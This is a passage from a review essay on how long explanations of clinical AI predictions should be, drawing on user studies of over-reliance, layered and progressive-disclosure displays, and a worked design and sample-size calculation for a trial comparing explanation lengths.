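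Some of the added information increased the clinicians' stress. High confidence scores raised their trust considerably but led to over-reliance, which lowered their accuracy. When the scores were low, clinicians agreed less often and took longer. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness could account for some of the differences between stages. Each stage also added a new kind of information rather than more of the factors behind the same prediction.

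In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied only the layout of the evidence in each explanation, using decision trees, flowcharts, tables or text with highlighted passages. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung disease, helped by a system that made more errors in some blocks of cases than in others.

| Layout | Accuracy | Time per case | Workload score (higher is harder) | Trust (out of 5) |
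|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 7.9 | 4.2 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but there was little room for improvement because doctors chose from only three diagnoses and were nearly always right. The differences in time, workload and trust were significant. Doctors took 18 seconds longer with a flowchart than with a table, although both contained the same evidence. The time an explanation takes to use therefore depends on its format as well as how much it contains.

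None of these experiments gave some clinicians a model's three largest contributions and others the full list, with the same prediction and layout. Researchers have often studied medical explanations with users, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 such studies. But the trials described here provide no direct evidence that clinicians decide better when an explanation includes more of what the model used. The case for longer clinical explanations depends on that claim, which remains largely untested, as does the opposite claim that three factors are enough.

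### Why detail might help, mislead or do nothing

Extra detail might help an expert spot a model's error, make wrong advice more convincing, or go unread. The trials give some indication of its effects. The radiology experiment allows a rough comparison because GPT-4 was sometimes wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and explanation were wrong.

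| Type of answer | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|
| Short answer | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but it helped only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often after 189 words of reasoning as after a short answer. This comparison is imprecise because GPT-4 made only four mistakes with step-by-step reasoning and five with short answers, not necessarily on the same patients. In Jabbour's experiment, heatmaps also gave clinicians no significant protection from the biased model.

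Individual clinicians do sometimes catch faults this way. One chief physician using AICare noticed that its written summary had flagged a digestive disease although the patient's record showed none. In screen recordings, senior clinicians checked the detail more than junior ones did, paging through the list of features about twice as often and inspecting points on the risk graph more than three times as often. Only three junior clinicians had usable recordings, though, and Zhu and colleagues did not report whether the extra checking led anyone to reject a wrong prediction.

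Extra material can make wrong advice convincing, and the 80% figure for the list of five diagnoses is the most striking evidence of this. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. A list of ten contributions might similarly lead a nurse to forget about a symptom that nobody had entered. In the breast ultrasound experiment, the misleading addition was a high confidence score. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that, in a more general experiment, explanations increased reliance mainly when the prediction was wrong.

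But explanations do not always have this effect. Clinicians who saw heatmaps from the biased model did slightly better than those who didn't, and radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did not follow more wrong diagnoses than those who saw short answers. The risk seems greatest when the added material suggests that the model is certain or has considered every possibility.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time if its step-by-step reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was right. Some of them may have recognised the correct diagnosis and ignored the faulty argument, but the figures are not evidence that they checked the reasoning closely before agreeing. In Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues' *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 14 intensive care clinicians saw two explanation methods give different sets of three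 main factors for the same alert. The disagreement did not worry them much as long as the alert was accurate.

People also overlooked an attention test hidden in the explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), although the researchers admit they hid it too well. But the general practitioners in Chu's experiment took 14 seconds longer per case when the system was often wrong. They took 28 seconds longer with a decision tree. They may have spent that time checking the explanation or rereading the patient's details, but either way they did not simply accept the answer.

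The trials best support the view that adding reasons makes little difference to how clinicians handle wrong advice, though they can't show whether clinicians skip the reasons or read them without seeing what is wrong. The trials give some support to the view that detail misleads clinicians, mostly when the detail is a confidence score or a list of alternatives. They give the least support to the view that detail helps experts catch errors.

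The trials also disagree about who would benefit from more detail. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly. In the AICare study, accuracy rose among senior clinicians and fell among junior ones, but this is weak evidence against Gaube's finding because one group had five people and the other had three.

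## Short explanations with further detail on request

Neither the trials nor the interviews suggest that one length is right for every patient. A layered explanation doesn't require a single length, because the software shows a short version first and provides the rest when the reader clicks or types a question.

Interface designers call this progressive disclosure. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) traces it back to the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and to word processors that hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes.

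A designer can fix in advance what the first layer contains and what follows it, readers can choose by asking questions, or the software can vary the order from case to case. Opinions differ on how much control readers need. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts and end-users rated interactivity differently.

### The hospital patient in three layers

For the invented hospital patient, the first layer could group related features under headings such as "breathing" (respiratory rate and oxygen saturation) and "circulation" (lactate, heart rate and blood pressure).

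| Layer | How the reader reaches it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First | It appears with the alert | A risk of 50%, compared with 5% for an average patient; breathing +1.4, circulation +0.6, everything else +1.0 |
| Second | One click | All ten contributions, under their headings |
| Third | A click on any line | Recent readings for that feature, and the risk if it had been average (29% for respiratory rate) |

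The three lines in the first layer add up to +3.0, the full difference between this patient and the average one. The three largest single features add up to only +2.1. Grouping features therefore shortens the list without changing the total.

Contributions inside a group can cancel out. Blood pressure lowered the score by 0.4, but a reader couldn't tell this from "circulation, +0.6". If white cell count and temperature had their own heading, "signs of infection", it would show exactly zero, as if neither had affected the score. The software can avoid this by printing the increases and decreases separately, so that the circulation line reads "+1.0, −0.4".

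### Grouping in intensive care

For *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (2020), Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser asked 21 nurses and doctors at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh to criticise five draft displays. The displays used SHAP values to explain a model that predicted whether a child in intensive care would die in hospital. The model had 146 features, many of which described the same measurement in different ways. One recorded whether creatinine had risen by more than a certain amount from its lowest value.

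Participants preferred to see one line for each measurement, such as blood pressure, instead of a line for every feature derived from it. They suggested an overview with details on request. In the final design, a bar chart shows groups of features, and the reader can hover over a bar to see the features in that group. A table and graphs beside the chart show the child's actual readings.

The readings matter because a contribution can be correct but clinically unimportant. For example, a low score on a consciousness scale may raise the predicted risk, but it is much less worrying if the child is sedated. Participants also wanted the average risk displayed prominently, since a risk of 40% means more when the average is 2%.

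Doctors liked displays they could explore, while nurses tended to prefer simple, static ones with minimal information they could act on. This complicates a layered design, because if nurses don't want to explore, the first layer has to contain everything they need. The preferences come from three group discussions at one hospital, and Barda and colleagues did not report testing the final display.

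### Choosing what comes first

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a model that used seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. Everyone ranked three explanations of the same prediction, and the participants were fairly clear about what they wanted to see first.

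| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of SHAP values | 1.26 | No normal ranges or trends |
| Table of three counterfactuals | 2.20 | Too many numbers to read quickly |
| Rule with two conditions | 2.53 | Too simple to add anything |

Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first. Ten thought the rule was too simple, much as the doctors in Ljubljana had complained about decision trees. The rule named two blood values that were enough to put the patient's risk between 67% and 100%. One cardiologist pointed out that such a wide range wouldn't help in deciding which of two patients to treat first.

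Eight participants wanted a combination of explanations. One suggested showing the bar chart by default and the counterfactuals on a click, and Haas and colleagues recommend this. Participants thought the counterfactuals would be most useful when a prediction looked doubtful. But six of them at first misread the three counterfactuals as a series of readings over time, and a clinician who opens the counterfactuals only occasionally, for the hardest cases, will have little practice in reading them.

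The study is sometimes better evidence for showing a full explanation by default than for showing a short one. With only seven inputs, a bar chart can cover everything the model used and still be quick to read, and the shortest explanation ranked last. Participants saw still images of one case, so none of them tried a short explanation with further detail on request.

The best default may differ between specialties. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. The perfusionists preferred a flowchart of yes-or-no checks to a table of probabilities or a counterfactual, but they were not offered a bar chart of contributions.

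### Letting readers ask

A conversational assistant lets readers choose what to see next. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared one with a dashboard that had separate tabs and charts for each kind of explanation. Both used the same heart disease model, SHAP values and counterfactuals. The researchers recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but analysed only five, because the other responses showed signs that people had misused AI or taken part just for the payment.

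One question was about which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. Four of the five participants gave the answer for that patient when using the assistant, but all five named the feature that mattered most to the model overall when using the dashboard. The dashboard displayed both rankings close together, and two participants wrote that they weren't sure which one the question was about. Showing more at once seems to have led these participants to the wrong information, although five people are too few to be confident of this.

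On ratings out of five, participants typically scored the assistant two points higher for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding, but no higher for trust or likely future use. All three interviewed participants wanted the assistant and the dashboard in one tool.

The assistant used a language model only to interpret requests. Other software calculated the answers and displayed them, so the language model could not alter the numbers. It could still misinterpret a request. In a separate test of 343 requests, it responded with the right action 87% of the time. One participant also mistook the language model for the model that had made the predictions.

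### What a simple first layer can hide

Springer and Whittaker's experiments show that a simple display can mislead people. They built a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up scores for individual words. One version showed only a meter with the overall rating. The other also coloured each word by its score.

Before trying the two versions, 74 online participants expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate than the plain meter. After using both, they split 37 to 37 over which they would choose in future. Some found the colours distracting, though a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Both versions used the same model, but about a quarter of those who chose the plain meter wrongly thought it took the context of the whole text into account.

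In a second study, with 12 students, half could reveal the coloured words only after they had finished writing, by clicking a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student read the result and wanted to click again for more, which gave Springer and Whittaker the idea of adding further layers. For a medical risk score, they propose a sequence that they did not test: the score with a sentence of explanation, then the main features, then similar patients, and finally a tool for changing the patient's values to see how the risk changes.

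Their reasons for starting simply are less convincing in a hospital. Participants thought less of the program when they saw words it had apparently misjudged, and the plain meter hid these errors, but a nurse needs to notice them. Detail can also cause people to reject a sound prediction, because some apparent errors are not errors. Several students objected that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, but earlier research has linked frequent use of the word to low mood.

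### How often people open the detail

If clinicians rarely open the second layer of an explanation, in practice they see only the short version. Usage records from older software are discouraging. *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* reports that general practitioners opened 188 (5%) of the 3,848 notifications they received over nine months, and that they opened the most in the first month. In *Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention*, primary care staff opened only 0.35% of alerts, although 10% of the general practitioners said they used the system often or always.

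These figures are only a rough guide, because neither system explained a machine learning model and the text behind the notification was the advice itself. But if nurses opened the second layer for 5% of alerts, the first layer would be the only explanation they saw for the other 95%.

One reason clinicians may not open the further detail is that it takes time. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* found that primary care doctors kept an alert open for a median of 15 seconds when they did not go straight on to the patient's record. At that rate, a nurse who opened the further detail for 20 patients would spend five minutes on it. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a general practitioner warned that doctors would not use a tool that required constant clicking. A clinician interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial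 intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* said of everyday practice, "I actually want to know less."

Showing detail in stages does not necessarily make it easier to absorb, either. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either summaries or detailed descriptions of the data behind an AI system, with or without progressive disclosure, which reveals detail in stages. People preferred the detailed versions even though they took more effort. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce that effort, but it made people feel they had learned more. In a related paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), the same researchers add that participants read parts of the detailed versions and overlooked others. The similar experiment described earlier found more support for showing detail in stages.

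### When the reader already agrees

Clinicians seem most likely to open an explanation when they disagree with the model. One participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to open an explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression of the patient. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, also found that explanations matter particularly when the clinician and the AI disagree. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends hiding complex explanations by default because a clinician who agrees with the AI often needs only the result.

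Showing a short explanation first, with further detail on request, saves time, but it fails when the clinician and the model agree for a bad reason. If a doctor ordered the invented patient's extra blood tests because she was worried, the high risk matches what she expected, so she has no reason to click for more detail. She then won't see that the model used her own worry as evidence, because that information is in the second layer, under "everything else".

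Real systems can have this problem too. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, an early warning system that predicts deterioration from patterns in nurses' records. Clinicians interviewed for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to know what was changing a patient's CONCERN score. If the score changed because nurses have been writing more notes, a nurse should know this before treating it as a second opinion.

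A conversational assistant doesn't solve the problem by itself, because people can't ask about omissions they don't suspect. Readers in the study by Xuan and colleagues seldom suspected any. Barbu and colleagues tested an assistant that suggested follow-up questions, which might help if the suggestions included "Does this score depend on anything the staff did?"

### Showing more without a request

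Software could also open the second layer automatically when a short explanation is likely to be inadequate. Six of the 14 clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues said the need for an explanation depended on how complex the patient's condition or the decision was, and two said it depended on experience. The table applies some possible rules to the invented patient.

| Open the second layer if | Does this apply? |
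|---|---|
| The groups named in the first layer would not have caused the alert by themselves | Yes: breathing and circulation alone give a risk of 27%, below the 40% threshold |
| A hidden contribution of 0.4 or more points the other way | Yes: blood pressure, at −0.4 |
| The score is within five points of the threshold | No: it is ten points above |

In the apartment study, a warning about strange combinations of rooms helped people, which gives some experimental support to a rule for unusual cases. Besides flagging missing or extreme readings, hospital software could measure how closely the patient resembles those in the training data, and show more detail when few are similar. A risk of 50% may be a well-supported estimate that half of such patients will deteriorate, so it does not in itself mean that the model is uncertain.

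The thresholds would need careful adjustment. If the rules applied to most patients, most explanations would be ten lines long again. If they applied to very few, staff might come to treat a short explanation as a sign that the prediction was safe. That would be a mistake, because a model can make a wrong prediction with high confidence about an ordinary patient. One of the biased models in Jabbour's experiment made wrong predictions because of patients' age, and 80-year-olds are common in hospital.

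For known weaknesses like this, a permanent line in the first layer is more reliable than a rule. Someone who has audited the full list can decide that the number of blood tests must always appear, however small its contribution. The first layer for the invented patient would then have four lines: breathing +1.4, circulation +0.6, blood tests ordered +0.4, and everything else +0.6.

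## Experiments that could set the right amount of detail

To choose an explanation's length by experiment, researchers first have to decide what a good length should achieve. Showing more factors is worthwhile if it improves decisions about patients enough to justify the extra reading time.

### The best length as a formula

Suppose the software lists the k largest contributions to a patient's score. For a given task, reader and model, the best k is the one that maximises

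V(k) = E[u(aₖ, s)] − c · tₖ

Here s is the patient's true condition, aₖ is what the reader does after seeing k factors, and u is the value of that action for a patient in that condition. E is the average over patients, tₖ is the average reading time in seconds, and c is the value lost for each second of reading. If k is zero, the reader sees only the score.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives an example of u for a doctor deciding whether to order an invasive biopsy. The value of u is 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for a biopsy that doesn't, and something in between, such as 0.5, for no biopsy. If that middle value is 0.5, a biopsy is the better choice whenever the chance of disease is above 50%.

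They also prove that an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation. Software calculates the contributions from the patient's readings and the model's output, so the list adds no information about the patient. Someone who had all the readings and knew exactly how they relate to the outcome would decide just as well without the list. Since reading takes time, the best k for that person is zero. Real nurses may benefit, because they may not have every reading in view or may misjudge how much one matters. Only an experiment with nurses can show how large that benefit is.

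Guo and colleagues compared ideal and less-than-ideal readers who judged whether a text classifier had learned from toxic comments. The readers were given the one to five most important features that a sparse autoencoder had found inside the classifier. A language model simulated the human readers. An ideal reader would have gained almost nothing after the third feature, but the simulated readers' accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with three features, 3 with four and 4 with five. Lengthening a list may therefore still help after it stops adding new information, at least for readers who don't make full use of what they see.

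### When the model is right and when it is wrong

The best k may be small when the model is right and large when it is wrong. If the score is correct, extra lines can only delay a nurse or talk her out of a good decision. If it is wrong, one of those lines may give her a reason to reject it. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. Then

accuracy(k) = p · R(k) + (1 − p) · W(k)

where R(k) is how often readers decide correctly when the model is right, and W(k) is how often they do so when it is wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

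| | 3 factors | 10 factors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the model is right | 90% | 88% |
| Correct decisions when the model is wrong | 30% | 43% |
| Overall, if the model is right in 80% of cases | 78% | 79% |
| Overall, if the model is right in 90% of cases | 84% | 83.5% |

With these figures, the full list gives better results than the short list unless the model is right more than about 87% of the time. A hospital that installed a more accurate model might therefore want to shorten the explanations.

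Reading time can also change how much detail is best. Suppose ten factors take ten seconds longer to read than three. With the less accurate model, the full list produces one more correct decision per 100 patients but adds about 17 minutes of reading. That time is well spent if the extra correct decision prevents a cardiac arrest, but not if it only saves a doctor a short walk to the bedside.

### Three levels of evaluation

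*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations of explanations into three levels. The last column gives an example of each level using the invented hospital patient.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formula stands in for quality | A three-line list leaves out 31% of the squared contributions |
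| Human-grounded | Often members of the public | A simplified task | People predict the model's score from three lines or ten |
| Application-grounded | People who would use the system | The real task, or one close to it | Nurses decide which patients need a doctor |

A formula takes little time or money to apply, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using one mainly when experiments with people have already shown that it measures something useful. No trial described earlier shows whether leaving out 31% is too much. Simplified tasks can help researchers study one influence at a time, such as the number of items, the time available or the reader's expertise. But if someone claims that an explanation helps in a particular application, Doshi-Velez and Kim expect a test in that application or on a closely related task.

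Such tests are uncommon. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) classed only 7% of the studies it reviewed as driven by a specific field of use, and found that researchers often recruited people from online panels in place of the real users.

### Ratings and simplified tasks that mislead

A simplified task and the real task can favour different explanations. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports two online experiments that used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

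In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with each kind of explanation in turn.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
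| Accuracy when the AI was right | – | 78% with similar plates, 81% with ingredients |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | – | 63% with similar plates, 48% with ingredients |

A designer who relied on the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy. Asking people which explanation they preferred after the real task would have led the designer to choose the ingredient list, even though people were more likely to accept wrong advice with it. Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to predict an AI's answer but can ignore it when making their own decisions.

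They then asked 11 people to judge meals while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them examine the explanations more closely. A trial on a ward should therefore not ask nurses to comment on each explanation as they work.

The two online experiments used different participants and paid them at different rates, so the task may not explain the whole change in preference. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

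### A fraud study that came out differently

Even a test with professionals doing their usual job can mislead if its setup is unrealistic. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three fraud analysts to review online purchases that a model had found hard to classify. The analysts saw the purchase details alone, the details and the model's score, or the details, the score and an explanation. Each explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter and listed the six largest of 111 possible contributions.

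*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts but showed them purchases they had not seen before. Half of the purchases in the original study were fraudulent, whereas the new study kept the real rate of 15%. It also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

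| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with purchase details only | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy with the model's score | 51.0% | 82.2% |
| Accuracy with the score and an explanation | 56.5% to 59.7% | 80.9% to 83.2% |
| Time with purchase details only | 60 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Time with the model's score | 45 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Time with the score and an explanation | 43 to 50 seconds | 58 to 67 seconds |

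In the original study, the model's score made analysts less accurate, and explanations seemed to repair some of the damage, though that improvement was not statistically significant. In the realistic version, the score made them more accurate, and explanations added nothing except time. (The times in the new study include ten minutes for every case that an analyst passed on.)

Accuracy was also a poor measure of success. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, an analyst who accepted every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, more often than any group in the study. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore calculated the percentage of possible revenue that would be lost through wrong decisions. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value and a wrongly blocked customer as a loss of 0.8 times that value. The loss was 8.9% with the score alone and 9.7%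 to 11.6% with explanations, but the differences were not significant.

Two further groups of purchases came with explanations that listed random or plainly irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts gave these explanations low ratings, but the losses were 9.0% and 9.7%, about the same as with real explanations. Analysts said they were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

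Amarasinghe and colleagues made several changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one reversed the result. Just three analysts took part, and they saw the explanations only after finishing the cases without them, so practice or tiredness could have affected their speed. Every explanation in both studies listed six features, so the results don't show whether two or twenty would have worked better.

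### A trial with five lengths

For the hospital model, researchers could randomly assign nurses and doctors to see 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 factors. Each participant would read the records of 30 past patients and decide whether to call for urgent help. The researchers would know which patients had gone on to deteriorate. The invented patient's explanation would look like this in each group, or arm, of the trial:

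| Factors shown | What this length adds | Risk implied by the listed factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the model's score of 50% | – |
| 1 | Respiratory rate | 11% |
| 3 | Lactate and oxygen saturation | 29% |
| 6 | Age, number of blood tests and blood pressure | 38% |
| 10 | Heart rate, creatinine, white cell count and temperature | 50% |

The groups must differ only in how many factors the explanation lists. If the three-factor group used a sparser model, as in the apartment experiments, a difference in decisions could come from the model. If the ten-factor group had smaller type or a table instead of a bar chart, the difference could come from the layout. Comparing a long list with a short counterfactual would change the type of explanation as well as its length. All groups also need the same access to the patient's readings. Otherwise the longer lists would give some participants medical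 facts that the others lacked, and the trial would partly test the value of those facts.

The shorter lists should end with a line for the remaining factors, or the trial would also measure the effect of a misleading display.

The researchers should include the model's errors at the rate and in the mixture that occur on the ward. Suppose a patient had many blood tests because of a routine research project, and the model treated them as a sign that clinicians were worried. An explanation would reveal this mistake if it listed six factors but not if it listed three. If a loose sensor had recorded a false oxygen reading, however, the reader would have to check the patient to find the error, however long the list. A trial that contained only errors like the first would exaggerate the benefit of longer lists.

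The time limit should match how long staff spend on such alerts at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that some of their analysts checked the explanations more carefully in the study than they would on a normal day. The analysts also pointed out that at work they regularly get feedback on their mistakes. A practice period with feedback would let nurses learn what the lines mean before the measurements begin.

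The main outcomes would be:

- accuracy, the share of patients for whom the participant made the right decision
- over-reliance, the share of the model's wrong recommendations that the participant followed
- reading time, from the moment the explanation appears to the decision

The researchers should also report how often participants rejected correct advice, because a display could reduce over-reliance simply by making people distrust everything.

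The experiment could include an extra group that sees three real factors and seven irrelevant ones. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 7 for random words. If irrelevant factors helped nurses as much as real ones, the benefit would come from slowing people down, which a hospital could do in other ways.

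### How many clinicians the trial needs

Suppose that participants with three factors make the right decision 70% of the time, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75% with ten. They use the 5% significance level, which means that if length made no difference, the trial would wrongly find one about one time in 20. They also want 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If every reading came from a different person, the number of readings in each arm would be

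n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25] / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets contain the variation in the two groups' results, and 0.05 is the difference to detect.

But 30 decisions by one nurse tell the researchers less than 30 decisions by different nurses, since a good nurse tends to do well on all of them. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If it is 0.05, the required number of readings rises by a factor of

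1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45

That makes about 3,060 readings, or 102 clinicians, per arm, and 510 clinicians for all five arms. Jabbour's experiment with biased models was nearly as large, with 457 participants, but most of the clinical trials described earlier were far smaller.

Giving each clinician more cases reduces the number of clinicians needed, but only up to a point. With 60 cases each, the trial would still need about 82 clinicians per arm, and with this correlation it would need at least 62 per arm however many cases each clinician had.

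A trial designed to detect a larger effect could be much smaller. Detecting a rise from 70% to 85% would take only about 120 independent readings per arm. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a 15-point difference, but seven extra lines seem unlikely to change decisions that much.

The figure of 102 also depends on the researchers naming one main comparison in advance, here three factors against ten. Five lengths make ten possible pairs, and testing all of them with a strict correction for chance findings would take about 173 clinicians per arm.

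Over-reliance is harder to measure than accuracy because it shows only when the model is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, each clinician sees only six wrong recommendations, which gives 612 such readings per arm. If clinicians follow about half of them, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points between arms, but not a difference of five. Adding more errors would help, but clinicians might notice how often the model failed and become more suspicious than they would be at work. Recruiting more clinicians would avoid that risk but cost more.

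The calculation also treats the patients as interchangeable. If everyone read the same 30 records, the result might depend on six unusual errors. The researchers could avoid this by drawing each person's cases from a pool of several hundred.

### Ways to make the trial smaller

In a crossover design, every clinician sees every explanation length, with six patients at each. The researchers compare each clinician's decisions across lengths, so differences in skill between clinicians largely cancel out. If length affects all clinicians similarly, about 198 would be enough in total, instead of 510.

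What people learn from an explanation of one length may carry over to the next. A nurse who has seen ten factors knows that the model uses blood tests, and she may remember this when she later sees only three. The short list would then seem safer than it is for someone who has never seen the full one. Varying the order at random prevents practice and tiredness from favouring one length, but people would still remember what they had already seen. The researchers could check for carry-over by analysing only the first length each person saw, although those data would be much too small to settle the question alone.

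Another way to save money is to screen the explanation lengths with simulated users and test only the promising ones on people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a program to give the right answer from the same information that a participant would see. If the program does no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation may contain nothing useful for the task. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report that results from such programs matched the fraud study's finding of no benefit.

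If screening eliminated two of the five lengths, the trial would need 306 clinicians, or about 119 with a crossover design. But *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), which applied the method to the fraud data, cautions that it measures how much an explanation helps to predict the answer, not how a person would decide. Unlike a person, a program doesn't get tired reading a long explanation. If the program already has all the patient's readings, it may also gain nothing from any explanation, for the same reason as the ideal reader, so screening could eliminate a length that would help a nurse.

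In the study by Nofshin and colleagues, real participants confirmed only seven of the 17 differences that simulated users had predicted.

Language models can also simulate participants. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested whether 14 models ranked explanations as people had in five earlier studies, and how agreement varied with the model and the task. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found, in an experiment about news headlines, that language models can show whether an effect exists and in which direction, but not reliably how large it is. The size matters here because a five-point gain could justify much more reading time than a one-point gain. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that the models can't stand in for people in situations too different from their training data, which might include reading an unfamiliar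 hospital display. The main risk of any screening is that it rules out the best explanation length before a nurse has tried it.

Guo and colleagues recommend first measuring how well people decide without an explanation. A small pilot with nurses who see only the score can do this, with less risk than starting with the full trial. If the nurses already use nearly all the information in the record, an explanation of any length can't help much, and the researchers can save the cost of the full trial.

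### Which result would favour which display

A short display would be the best choice if people read three factors faster than ten and did about as well with them, both overall and when the model was wrong. To show this, the researchers would have to decide in advance the largest drop in accuracy they would accept with the short list. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real one. If they allowed a drop of five percentage points, and accuracy was 70% with both lists, they would need about 1,320 independent readings per arm, close to the original figure. If they allowed only two points, they would need more than 8,000.

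If accuracy kept rising up to ten factors, or if over-reliance fell enough to prevent serious mistakes, the full list would be better, as long as the gain was worth the reading time. If people did as well with six factors as with ten, the hospital could drop the last four. If they decided just as well with the score alone, the hospital would have no reason to show factors for this task, though an auditor might still need them.

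A layered display would be promising if the best explanation length differed between kinds of cases that the software or the nurse could recognise in advance. For example, listing ten factors might help with patients unlike those in the training data but only slow nurses down with the rest. A benefit that appeared only when the model was wrong would not be enough by itself, because nobody knows at the time which predictions are wrong.

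The five-arm trial could not show that a layered display works, because its participants have no second layer to open. A follow-up trial could compare three fixed factors, ten fixed factors, and three factors with the other seven one click away. It should record how often people open the second layer when the model is wrong. If they did so in only 5% of those cases, the layered display would prevent few of the mistakes that the full list prevents, even if everyone who clicked made the right decision.
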